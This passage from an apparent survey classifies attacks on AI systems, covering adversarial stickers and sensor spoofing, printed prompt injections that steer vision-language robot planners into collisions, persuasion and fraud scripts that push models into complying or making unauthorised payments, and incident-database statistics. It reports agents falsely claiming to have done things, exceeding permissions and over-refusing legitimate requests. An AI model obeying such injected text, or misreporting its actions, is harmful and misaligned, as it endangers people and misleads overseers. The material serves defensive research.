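The attacker who left a comment on the council's roadworks page could print the same words on a poster and hang it beside the delivery robot's route. If the robot's planning model reads signs, the words might mislead it as they did on the web page. The attack would then be physical instead of digital, but it would exploit the same weakness in the model.

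Pispa and Halunen accept the distinction between physical and digital, one of Comiter's two axes, for describing a single attack. They reject it for vulnerabilities because the attack channel depends on where and how people use a system. Suppose the company uses its signal reader in the robot and also on a website where residents upload photographs of broken signals. Both products have the sticker flaw. An attacker will most likely use a physical object against the robot, but has to send a file to the website. Whether the flaw was called "physical" or "digital" would therefore depend on the product.

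Defenders of the distinction reply that physical attacks are harder to carry out and need different tests because they face limits that digital attacks don't. Both sides can be right if the labels apply only to attacks, as they do here. But the labels are useful only if those limits make a real difference, and researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether they do.

### How a pattern survives the street

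*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the main limits on physical attacks. A vehicle's distance and angle to a sign change as it approaches, so a pattern on the sign changes size and shape in the picture. Light, weather and dirt also alter how the pattern looks. A printer can't reproduce every colour exactly, and a camera may miss very small changes. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background. The vehicle also takes many pictures, so fooling the model in one frame may achieve nothing.

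Attackers can overcome much of this by designing the pattern for many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method Expectation Over Transformation. It looks for the altered pattern *x*′ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E<sub>t∼T</sub>[ log P(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) ] − λ · E<sub>t∼T</sub>[ d(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

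*x* is the original pattern, and *t* is one way of viewing it, such as from the left in dim light. *T* is the range of views, and E is the average over views drawn from that range. P is the probability the model assigns to *y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The second half measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily to penalize that difference. The method searches for a pattern that fools the model on average across the views without changing the object's appearance too much.

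A program simulates a batch of views, uses the gradient to find the small changes that would help most across the batch, makes them, and repeats with new views. Suppose pattern A gives "walk" a probability of 99% from one position and 5% from nine others, while pattern B gives it 70% from all ten. A is better for someone who alters a single image file. But its average log probability over the ten views is −2.70, compared with −0.36 for B, so the method selects B.

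Athalye and colleagues used this to make the 3D-printed turtle that Comiter mentions. In 100 photographs from various positions, a standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 and gave another wrong label in 16. The attack was less successful on a printed baseball, which was classified as "espresso", as intended, in 59 photographs. Physical conditions still constrained the attack, since covering a wider range of views generally required a more visible change to the object.

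Digital attackers can face a milder version of the same problem. A website may shrink an uploaded photograph or change its brightness before the model receives it. When Athalye and colleagues simulated such changes, along with rotation and noise, their altered images still produced the chosen wrong answer 96.4% of the time on average. The physical limits are therefore partly a matter of degree, depending on how much the pattern changes before it reaches the model.

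### From test signs to commercial cars

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had built the classifier themselves, so they could use its parameters to design the stickers. The attack worked in every photograph taken from a set of fixed positions, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a car moving at up to 20 mph. But they had cropped these pictures to the sign by hand, and with looser, partly random cropping, the success rate averaged 70%.

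Researchers disagreed about whether the cropping mattered. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors on the same pictures and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A classifier receives a picture that is already mostly sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, and the box it draws is usually slightly off. Lu and colleagues suggested that these small errors disrupt the pattern, and said there was no evidence that a physical object could fool a detector.

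Such evidence soon followed. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an attack called ShapeShifter, which used Expectation Over Transformation to make stop signs that one of those detectors consistently misclassified as other objects. After ShapeShifter, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. But success against one system doesn't show how many others are vulnerable.

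*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector, including that of Eykholt and colleagues. They designed the patterns on two public AI models because the cars' own software was secret. They then drove each car at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, past altered stop signs, 25 mph signs or both, depending on which the car could recognise. They tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public AI model three times.

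Two of the 30 worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred from one model to another.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the gap. In one experiment, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to keep it from detecting the sign throughout the approach, because one correct reading is enough for the car to remember it.

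Suppose a car reads the sign from the stop-sign study ten times, and the stickers have an independent 84.8% chance of fooling it each time. If the car goes by the majority of its readings, the attack succeeds about 99% of the time. If the car remembers any correct reading, the attack succeeds only 19% of the time (0.848¹⁰). Real readings aren't independent, since an attack may fail mainly at certain distances. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in tests on public models, the stop-sign method's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

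Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car that showed no evidence of memory also resisted every attack, and the car that failed to resist did have memory. Three attempts are also few, since an attack that works 30% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display, so the tests don't show how a self-driving car would have behaved.

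Memory also helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because fooling the car once is enough. For one published method tested on models the attacker couldn't inspect, the estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one. The delivery robot would gain little from such a memory, because a pedestrian signal changes and the robot has to read it again each time.

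These results support the distinction, at least for patterns that hide signs. A method's success rate on altered image files is weak evidence of whether it would work on the road.

### Attacks on the sensor's reading

A sticker changes the scene, and the camera records the changed scene accurately. Other attacks corrupt the sensor's reading before any model receives it. False GPS signals hijacked a drone this way, and laser pulses aimed at a lidar can make it register an object on an empty road.

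The usual defence is to compare readings from different sensors, but Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that keeps the false lidar points consistent with the camera image. Its designers tested it on eight models, five of which combined lidar with a camera.

In another lidar experiment that Gupta and Passerone cite, researchers put 3D-printed polyhedrons in the sensor's view, and detection models classified them as vehicles. The lidar had measured real objects, so the vulnerability was in the models, as with the stickers. If the lidar's readings instead show an object that doesn't exist, the vulnerability is environmental, and retraining the model won't correct the readings.

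Some attacks fall between the two. GhostStripe, which Gupta and Passerone also describe, uses flickering lights that people don't see as stripes, but a camera that records each picture row by row captures them as stripes across a traffic sign. A camera that recorded every row at once would stop the attack, and a model trained on striped signs might too, so both labels may apply to the vulnerability. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera's lens, which leaves the street unchanged but slightly alters every picture the model receives until someone cleans the lens.

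*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* shows how easily labels for an attack's channel can be applied inconsistently. Its comparison of attacks calls sensor spoofing physical and adversarial attacks digital, although the survey also warns about adversarial examples made for the real world. Under that scheme, a sticker on a traffic sign could count as digital. It also calls malicious commands to a robot physical, apparently because their consequences are physical, even though an attacker may type them.

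Labels are more consistent when they depend on what the attacker changes. The sticker, the laser, the flickering light and the lens sticker are all physical. If the attacker breaks into the robot's software and rewrites the lidar data, the attack is digital, even if the model receives the same false numbers. Some attacks have both a digital and a physical step. Gupta and Passerone mention "phantom" attacks, which show fake pedestrians or speed limits on an electronic display. If the attacker breaks into a roadside advertising screen to do this, the break-in is digital and the image shown to passing cars is physical.

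### Written instructions on signs

Robots increasingly use vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and can plan actions in words. Because such a model can read, an attacker no longer needs a carefully computed pattern and can write instructions on a poster instead. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) calls this attack "physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism".

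*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its way. A vision-language model used each camera image to decide whether to drive on. The attacker's printed sign was either on the other vehicle or off to one side. The table shows how often the model chose to drive on, which would have caused a collision.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign to one side |
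|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something, then treated the sign as a reason to think it was safe to go. In a flight simulator, a drone always chose the safe rooftop when there was no sign, but it chose the dangerous one in 92% of landings when a sign was placed there.

Burbano and colleagues chose each sign's wording and colours with a program that tested many combinations. Wording usually mattered more than colour. With GPT-4o in a simulated drone searching for a police car, poorly chosen words never worked, well-chosen words in plain colours worked 86.5% of the time, and better colours raised this to 92%. In the landing task, signs worked better on new pictures if they had been designed for a set of pictures rather than one. Signs designed for a single picture succeeded 84.4% of the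 time on that picture but 48.4% on new ones, while those designed for a set succeeded 72.8% of the time on that set and 71.4% on new ones.

Later studies assume a less informed attacker. Burbano and colleagues supposed that the attacker knew the model's standing instructions, but *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out to attack with printed text alone, without knowing what the user has asked. Samarakoon and colleagues put 20 different notes, one at a time, on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables. They gave the models photographs of the table and recorded the plans, so the arm never moved. In 5,670 trials, including a harmless control note that never changed the result, the models differed a great deal:

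| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it when they mentioned it | Attacks that succeeded | After an instruction to ignore text in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives almost exactly the third. GPT-4o ignored most notes but usually followed those it mentioned, while Gemini mentioned more notes and followed a smaller share of those. A developer can reduce the risk by making a model notice fewer notes or making it less likely to follow them. Relying on the model to miss notes seems risky, because a model that reads better would notice more of them. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, and those that claimed some authority worked best. Stating the sorting rule in full made the attacks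 more successful overall, partly because the notes could then rewrite it.

Distance still limits written attacks. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested printed misleading notes in more than 200 photographs taken through smart glasses, a device that might guide a blind person past stairs. On the most vulnerable of 12 models, the notes worked 66.7% of the time from 1 metre and 28.6% from 2.5 metres. With GPT-4o, the rate fell from 26.2% to zero. Dim light and an oblique angle usually mattered less, probably because people design lettering to stay readable in poor conditions, whereas a computed pattern may depend on fine detail that a camera loses.

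People may overlook these notes even when the camera captures them. Li and colleagues also tried notes written in languages the wearer couldn't read and in fluorescent ink visible only under ultraviolet light.

A hostile poster is a physical attack, but it has the same vulnerability labels as the hostile comment on the web page. A model that treated the words as information rather than instructions would resist both, and so would a robot whose other software refused to act on them. This supports Pispa and Halunen's objection, but channel labels are still useful for classifying attacks, because a poster has to be near the robot and a web comment doesn't.

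### Which defence decisions depend on the channel

The channel affects how a company tests its system and where it adds protection. For the delivery robot, the main decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Physical attack | Digital attack |
|---|---|---|
| How to test | Approach altered signals at several distances, by day and night, and count whole crossings | Alter image files and count wrong answers |
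| What to protect | Signals, lenses and the view of the street | Files, accounts and the link from camera to model |
| Whether to compare sensors | Yes, unless the attacker can mislead them consistently | Less useful if the attacker controls the computer that receives all the readings |
| When to inspect | In the conditions where the attack works | Whenever files or software change |

Inspection times matter because some physical attacks are nearly invisible for much of the day. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that mislead sign recognition only when headlights shine on them at night, so an inspection at noon could easily miss them.

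Other decisions are the same for physical and digital attacks. If the model misreads altered signals, the company has to train it better, with examples that should include both stickers and small changes to files. A range sensor that stops the robot for an approaching van helps whether a sticker or an altered file made the signal reader output "walk", as long as the attacker can't also interfere with the sensor or the brakes.

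A text filter can read the words on a web page directly, but it needs some adjustment for a poster, because software first has to find the words in the picture. Samarakoon and colleagues blocked every attack by covering all the text, but this would work poorly for a robot that has to read house numbers. Li and colleagues blurred only text that a second model flagged as suspicious. In close-up, well-lit photographs, this cut the success rate of false directions on the most vulnerable model from 100% to 11.5%. Neither team tested an attacker who adapts to the filter, and the models in these experiments are no longer among the strongest.

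Burbano and colleagues also doubt that robots can always require proof of who wrote a sign. That may work in a home, where only a few people give orders, but a robot on a public street may have to follow a road worker's handwritten notice. The company could let unverified signs make the robot stop or take a longer route, but never let them overrule a "wait" signal. An attacker with a poster could still delay deliveries, but couldn't use it to send the robot into traffic.

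## Can a model be the victim of social engineering?

Suppose a delivery company's app lets customers message a language model that can unlock a delivery robot's lid. A thief writes that she is the customer's daughter, that her father is ill and that his medicine is inside, and the model opens the lid. Most people would call it social engineering if a human courier handed over the parcel after hearing the same story, but researchers disagree about whether the term applies when the target is a model.

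### Two views of the term

Yu and colleagues define social engineering as the manipulation of individuals and enterprises, and explain it by human psychology. By that definition, the thief made a digital attack on a model-based vulnerability, because the model has no trust to exploit. It turned text into a command that it should not have issued, much as an image classifier turns a sticker into "walk". Engineers could fix this by retraining the model or making the lid require a code, but a course for staff would not help.

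*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) argues that web agents inherit the blind spots that social engineers exploit in people. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* goes further, calling prompt injection "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". That seems too broad, since a web comment that orders an agent to email some addresses may contain no lie and offer no reason to obey.

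*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) proposes a separate term, "synthetic social engineering", where "synthetic" refers to the target. An attempt needs a hostile purpose, a misleading claim, and a social cue such as authority or obligation. Boots doesn't assume that a model feels trust or duty. The thief's story would qualify, but the bare order would not. A message that falsely reports the user's approval and tells the agent to proceed would be both synthetic social engineering and prompt injection.

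Much of this dispute is about words, but experiments can show whether knowing how to manipulate people helps predict how models fail.

### Persuasion experiments

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated drug, two requests it often refuses. They tried seven principles of persuasion that their co-author Robert Cialdini, a psychologist, had described in people. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone without the persuasive cue. To test authority, for example, the user said that Andrew Ng, a famous AI developer, had promised the model would help. In the control, the user attributed the promise to Jim Smith, described as someone who knew nothing about AI.

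The experiment consisted of 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each combination of request, principle and version. A language model judged that GPT-4o mini had complied in 33.3% of the control conversations and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, newer models that reason before answering. The requests, made across 126,000 conversations, were for help making six regulated substances. The table gives compliance without and with persuasion, averaged over each study's requests.

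| Principle | Typical cue | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert is behind the request | 18% → 84% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The model has just granted a milder request | 10% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 64% → 75% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 49% → 57% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | Little time remains | 31% → 81% | 54% → 63% |
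| Social proof | Others do the same | 46% → 57% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | The user claims a bond, such as family | 16% → 50% | 23% → 45% |
| All | | 33% → 72% | 35% → 51% |

The effect persisted but was less than half as large. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning, for instance writing that the user was trying to "butter me up". The smaller effect isn't necessarily due to better models, because the requests were different too. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so the results provide little evidence about requests that a model always refuses.

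They suggest that models learn these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and then from training that rewards polite and helpful answers. They call the weakness "sociological, not technical". However, in the 2025 study, compliance with the drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the seven control prompts, none of which was meant to persuade. Ordinary differences in wording could therefore matter as much as any of Cialdini's principles, an effect that is hard to explain by human psychology.

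Another technique that works on people, door-in-the-face, has opposite effects on different models. Someone makes a large request, accepts a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original field experiment with people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tried it on nine models in August 2026. The smaller request was for a negative opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind deserved some criticism. The larger one was to rank every such institution, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

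| Model | Asked directly | Asked after refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar rates when asked directly, so nobody could have predicted from those rates that the technique would help with one and backfire with the other. The technique also did not significantly raise any model's compliance with refused requests from public test sets. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan concludes that human techniques carry over to models "one model family at a time".

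### Fraud against agents

Agents can lose money as well as say things they shouldn't. *SEA* (He, Han et al., 2026) simulated frauds against agents that could make payments and look up passwords for a user. GPT-5.4 played the fraudster, following scripts that the researchers had based on real cases and checked with anti-fraud specialists. In the main test, the fraudster could only send messages. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised payment or leaked sensitive information.

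On the 160 Chinese tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Among the ten models that also did the English tasks, the range was 38.8% to 94.4%. In one successful trick, also familiar from frauds on people, the attacker asks for a ¥50 registration fee and later for ¥3,000 or more. The agent judges each request separately without adding up the risk.

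He and colleagues also had language models write attack scripts. Against Qwen3-8B, the best of these succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the human scripts. This gap is the best evidence that experience of defrauding people carries over to defrauding agents. But the machine-written scripts also had simpler faults, such as mentioning user details that didn't exist, so human insight may not explain the whole gap.

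Boots tested an agent running Qwen3-4B, another small model, that had agreed to help check a document. A second agent later asked it to release the document to outsiders, which the user had not allowed. The first agent tried to exceed its permission in 43.3% of cases. This rose to 96.7% when the second agent added that the first had already agreed to help and should follow through. Only this reminder differed between the two versions.

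### Where the likeness fails

Some text that influences a model would have no effect on a person. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts prompt injections into six types by how the attacker builds the text, and social engineering is only one of them. Another type imitates the formatting that marks a message as coming from the system, much as forged letterhead is used to deceive people. A third disguises the text, for instance by encoding it or adding a meaningless string of characters found by a search program.

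Damianakis and Psounis found social engineering in 29.5% of 4,663 attack templates from public test sets. They also examined 4,000 templates from a contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Social engineering appeared in 67% of these, fake formatting in 76% and disguised text in 69%, so attackers often combined techniques. These figures count attempts, most of which failed.

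Resisting a fraudster and resisting an injected command also seem to be separate abilities. When He and colleagues added commands to their frauds, such as "ignore safety rules", the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%. Against Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the command made the model more cautious. A company that tests its agent only with the tricks used on people could miss a vulnerability to injected commands.

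Attackers can also retry more easily against a model than against a person. A courier who heard repeated versions of the story about the sick father would be suspicious, but a model that starts each conversation afresh wouldn't know about earlier attempts unless the company's software kept count. In two public contests that Damianakis and Psounis analysed, about 2% of the distinct submissions succeeded. If every new message had an independent 2% chance, an attacker would need about 35 messages for an even chance of success. Real attempts aren't independent, so the number could be much higher or lower.

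Finally, copies of a model share its weaknesses. In the 2025 persuasion study, the commitment prompts worked in all 2,000 conversations. In the phishing exercise at the German university, even the emails written by a human expert got clicks from only about a quarter of recipients. Staff differ in experience and mood, but a message that gets one robot to open its lid will probably work on every robot running the same model. A second approval therefore adds little if it comes from another copy.

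### The deceived employee

The comparison with people is most useful for deciding what an agent should be allowed to do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. In 2025, outside researchers reported an email, disguised as a meeting follow-up, which falsely told the assistant it had full authorisation to send an employee's details to a "compliance" system. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

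OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so a separate system limits the size of the refunds. Likewise, when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a program can block the transfer, or show the user the information and ask for confirmation. OpenAI advises developers to place the same controls on an agent as they would on a human in the same job.

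These controls need adjusting for agents. A $20 limit per refund works fairly well for staff, because a fraudster has to deceive them one at a time. But if the same message works on an agent 1,000 times, the company loses $20,000, so it also needs a limit on total refunds.

OpenAI has likened prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), a comparison that The Decoder calls misleading. Critics worry that it leads companies to the wrong defence. Companies often respond to social engineering with awareness training. The nearest equivalent for a model is more training or a warning in its standing instructions, but it may need less access instead.

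The fraud tests give this objection some support. A safety warning cut the success rate of fraud against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, but the rate was still 45.0% when the fraudster added injected commands. The warned model also refused 55% of legitimate requests. Training worked better for Qwen3-8B, cutting the rate from 84.3% to 38.8% while the model still completed 87.5% of legitimate tasks. But a company wouldn't give free use of its bank account to an employee who fell for more than a third of frauds. OpenAI's 2026 article reaches much the same conclusion as the critics, since its main recommendation is to limit the damage a deceived agent can do. The objection applies to companies that borrow the term "social engineering" and rely only on making models aware of fraud.

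### From the agent to its user

Some attacks deceive an agent and then a person. Suppose thieves want the delivery robots to wait in a quiet car park. They can't order the detour themselves because the operator has to approve it.

| Step | Label if only people can be victims | Label if models can be victims too | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as the council, the thieves email the planning agent that a bridge is closed | Digital | Social engineering | Making the agent check closures on the council's own website |
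| The agent recommends the detour and tells the operator that the council has confirmed the closure | Social engineering | Social engineering | Showing the operator the original email and its sender |
| The thieves break open the lids in the car park | Physical | Physical | Stronger lids |

The two views disagree only about the first step. In the second step, the agent may pass on a false claim in good faith, without being told to lie, as an honest secretary would. This is still social engineering, because the operator would have refused the detour if he had known who wanted it and why.

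The agent may also make the claim more convincing without the thieves' help. He and colleagues counted statements in which an agent said it had done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool needed to do it. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such statements in the 160 Chinese tasks. An operator who reads "I have checked with the council" should therefore be able to see whether the agent did.

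OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has separate entries for the first two steps in its list for agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* calls them "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". An investigator can easily miss the hijack. SecureFlag, a security training company, points out that the user performs the final action and the logs record the user's approval. The organization might then retrain the user but leave the agent open to emails from anyone.

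*Are You Sure?* (2026) studies how people respond when an agent misleads them, and argues that the critical failure is a trusted delegate's harmful action rather than the user's mistaken belief. This argument fits an agent that acts alone better than it fits the detour, where nothing happens until the operator agrees.

A second model might also take the operator's place. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent tried to get another to approve its requests. The second agent approved 27% of the time when the first made no false claims, and 40% to 44% of the time when it made them. Conversations with false claims may have differed in other ways, so the false claims may not account for the whole increase.

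If only people can be victims, replacing the operator with a model changes the second step from social engineering to digital, even if the agent's message is identical. The new label sounds odd, but it shows the company that a staff course can no longer help and that engineers have to fix the approval step. The thieves' pretext is still worth recording because whoever tests the new approver will want to try it.

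## Do the categories fit recorded incidents and help defenders?

The thieves' story about a closed bridge would be one entry in the delivery company's incident log. Public collections hold many more cases, which can give a rough idea of how often real attacks fall into each category and whether a label would have helped anyone respond. But these collections include only attacks that someone noticed and reported.

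### Techniques that real attackers have used

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three labels that ATLAS uses to rate the strength of evidence for a technique. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research setting. It is Demonstrated if it has worked in a realistic demonstration or a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker. It is Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The sticker attack would be Feasible once a laboratory copy of the signal reader misread the stickers, Demonstrated once hired testers sent a real robot across the road, and Realized once a thief did so.

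Users can now filter the catalogue by these labels to separate mature threats from emerging ones (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). MITRE also now releases updates monthly, so a label can change quickly. The table shows some of the labels MITRE assigned in the July 2026 release, with the nearest category from the two simple groupings.

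| ATLAS technique | Nearest category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | Data-based | Realized |
| Evade AI Model | Model-based | Realized |
| Extract AI Model | Model-based | Realized |
| Infer Training Data Membership | Model-based | Feasible |
| Valid Accounts (using someone else's login) | Environmental | Realized |
| Physical Environment Access | Physical | Demonstrated |
| User Execution (a user opens or runs something harmful) | Social engineering, in part | Realized |

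Attackers have exploited all three categories of vulnerability (data, model and environment). The evidence for physical attacks is weaker, which fits the tests on commercial cars, in which most attacks on sign recognition failed. But physical attacks may also leave little trace in a company's logs, so some may have gone unrecorded.

The evidence for social engineering is hard to judge from these labels. User Execution covers people deceived by an attacker, but also people who install an infected package without being contacted by anyone. Real cases of the second kind alone would make the whole entry Realized. A narrower entry, Malicious Link, covers users tricked into clicking a link and is only Demonstrated. Phishing is common, but ATLAS records attacks on systems that use AI, not phishing in general.

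MITRE divides the ways of making adversarial examples into several techniques. It gives the label Realized to Manual Modification, in which the attacker alters an input by hand and may rely on trial and error. Methods that use full knowledge of the model to calculate the best change, such as the fast gradient sign method, are labeled only Demonstrated. A company that tests its signal reader only with calculated patterns could therefore miss the cruder changes that real attackers have used.

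The labels don't measure how easy a technique is or how often attackers use it. Anyone can read a company's technical blog to plan an attack, but this technique is labeled only Feasible, presumably because attackers rarely reveal what they have read. A single real incident is enough for a technique to be labeled Realized. Some entries also overlap, so one attack can fall under two labels. The yellow-dot attack fits both Training Data Poisoning, which is Realized, and Poison AI Model, which includes training a model on poisoned data and is only Demonstrated.

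### Where incidents cluster

Counting incidents should give a better idea of frequency. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They report assigning every incident by hand to one of 29 vulnerability groups, using its description, setting and database tags. They then arranged the groups in seven domains.

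| Domain | Incidents | Largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Output and interface | 182 | Toxic or misleading output (66) |
| Input and data | 110 | Prompt injection and manipulation (42) |
| Model behaviour | 108 | False output (33) |
| Infrastructure and life cycle | 76 | Misconfigured access points (25) |
| Privacy and compliance | 68 | Leaks of personal information (35) |
| Security and access control | 65 | Leaked models and related property (20) |
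| Human factors and feedback loops | 15 | Failure to bring in a person (10) |

These counts add up to 624, only about half the number of incidents in the collection, so they are a rough guide at best.

The seven domains don't correspond to data, model and environment. The input and data domain, for example, contains poisoned training data but also adversarial examples, which count as model-based here. Re-sorting the groups that most clearly describe exploitable weaknesses gives:

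| Category | Groups | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Data-based | Poisoned training data (31), manipulated or unreliable labels (20) | 51 |
| Model-based | Adversarial inputs (17), membership inference (14), model extraction (12) | 43 |
| Environmental | Misconfigured access points (25), leaked models (20), insecure interfaces (19), supply chain (15) | 79 |
| Model-based and environmental | Prompt injection and manipulation | 42 |

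Every category has many incidents, and the environmental category has the most even when prompt injection is excluded. This supports including ordinary software flaws in the grouping. The sorting is approximate, because unreliable labels can be honest mistakes and the supply-chain group includes models with backdoors as well as infected software.

These four rows contain 215 incidents, or about a third of the total. Most of the others concern biased, false or harmful output, which can occur without an attacker. Some, such as the 25 deepfake incidents, involve people using AI to deceive others. The groupings aren't meant to cover either kind, so a company that used only them could not classify many of the failures it is likely to encounter.

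The counts are even less informative about attack channels. The adversarial-input group includes both patches, which an attacker can print and put in front of a camera, and invisible noise, which usually means altering a file. The total of 17 therefore doesn't show how many attacks were physical.

### What incident reports miss

The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports and public submissions. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) points out that this favours visible and newsworthy events. False information may be over-represented because it is meant to attract attention. A technical attack may never appear because the company quietly fixes the flaw or nobody detects the attacker.

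Uneven reporting can greatly distort an incident database. Suppose there are 100 cases of offensive chatbot output and 100 backdoored models, and the database records 50 of the former but only two of the latter. It would show 25 times as many cases of offensive output as backdoored models, although both were equally common.

This bias also affects the CORTEX risk scores. Muhammad and colleagues give each group a likelihood *L* from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks among the groups, and an impact *I* on the same scale. They combine the two in a formula that rises steeply at first and then levels off:

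U = 1 − e<sup>−3 × (L × I) / 25</sup>

U makes up 35% of the final score. The rest comes from five ratings of the system and its setting, such as how exposed the system is to the public and how closely regulators watch it. In the worked example, a general-purpose chatbot, these ratings are the same for every vulnerability and add 0.4375 to each score. The ranking therefore depends only on U, which is based on likelihood and impact.

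Adversarial inputs have a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4, which gives U = 0.617 and a final score of 0.653, or "moderate". If many such attacks had gone unnoticed and the true likelihood were 4, U would be 0.853 and the score 0.736, or "high". Muhammad and colleagues run simulations in which likelihood varies by up to 10% either way, but this range is far too small to account for attacks that people rarely detect.

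### Which reports vendors accept

A vulnerability category is more useful if it helps a report reach someone who will act on it. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, or publish rules for reporting them without payment. Piao and colleagues looked for such policies at 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

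From those policies they extracted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities, counting the same type again whenever another company listed it. They sorted these into three categories:

| Category | How the policies describe the vulnerability | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | By the security goal it breaks, such as keeping one customer's data from another | 32 | 91% |
| AI models | By the kind of attack or weakness, such as model extraction or data poisoning | 58 | 69% |
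| AI features | By what the product does, such as giving false or harmful answers | 50 | 50% |

Acceptance varies widely among model-based vulnerabilities. Nine of ten mentions of model extraction were in scope, compared with only three of 11 mentions of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its developer's rules. Who is harmed explains this difference better than where the weakness is, since both weaknesses are in the model and both are hard to remove completely. Extraction takes valuable property from the vendor, whereas Google argues in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Google adds that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

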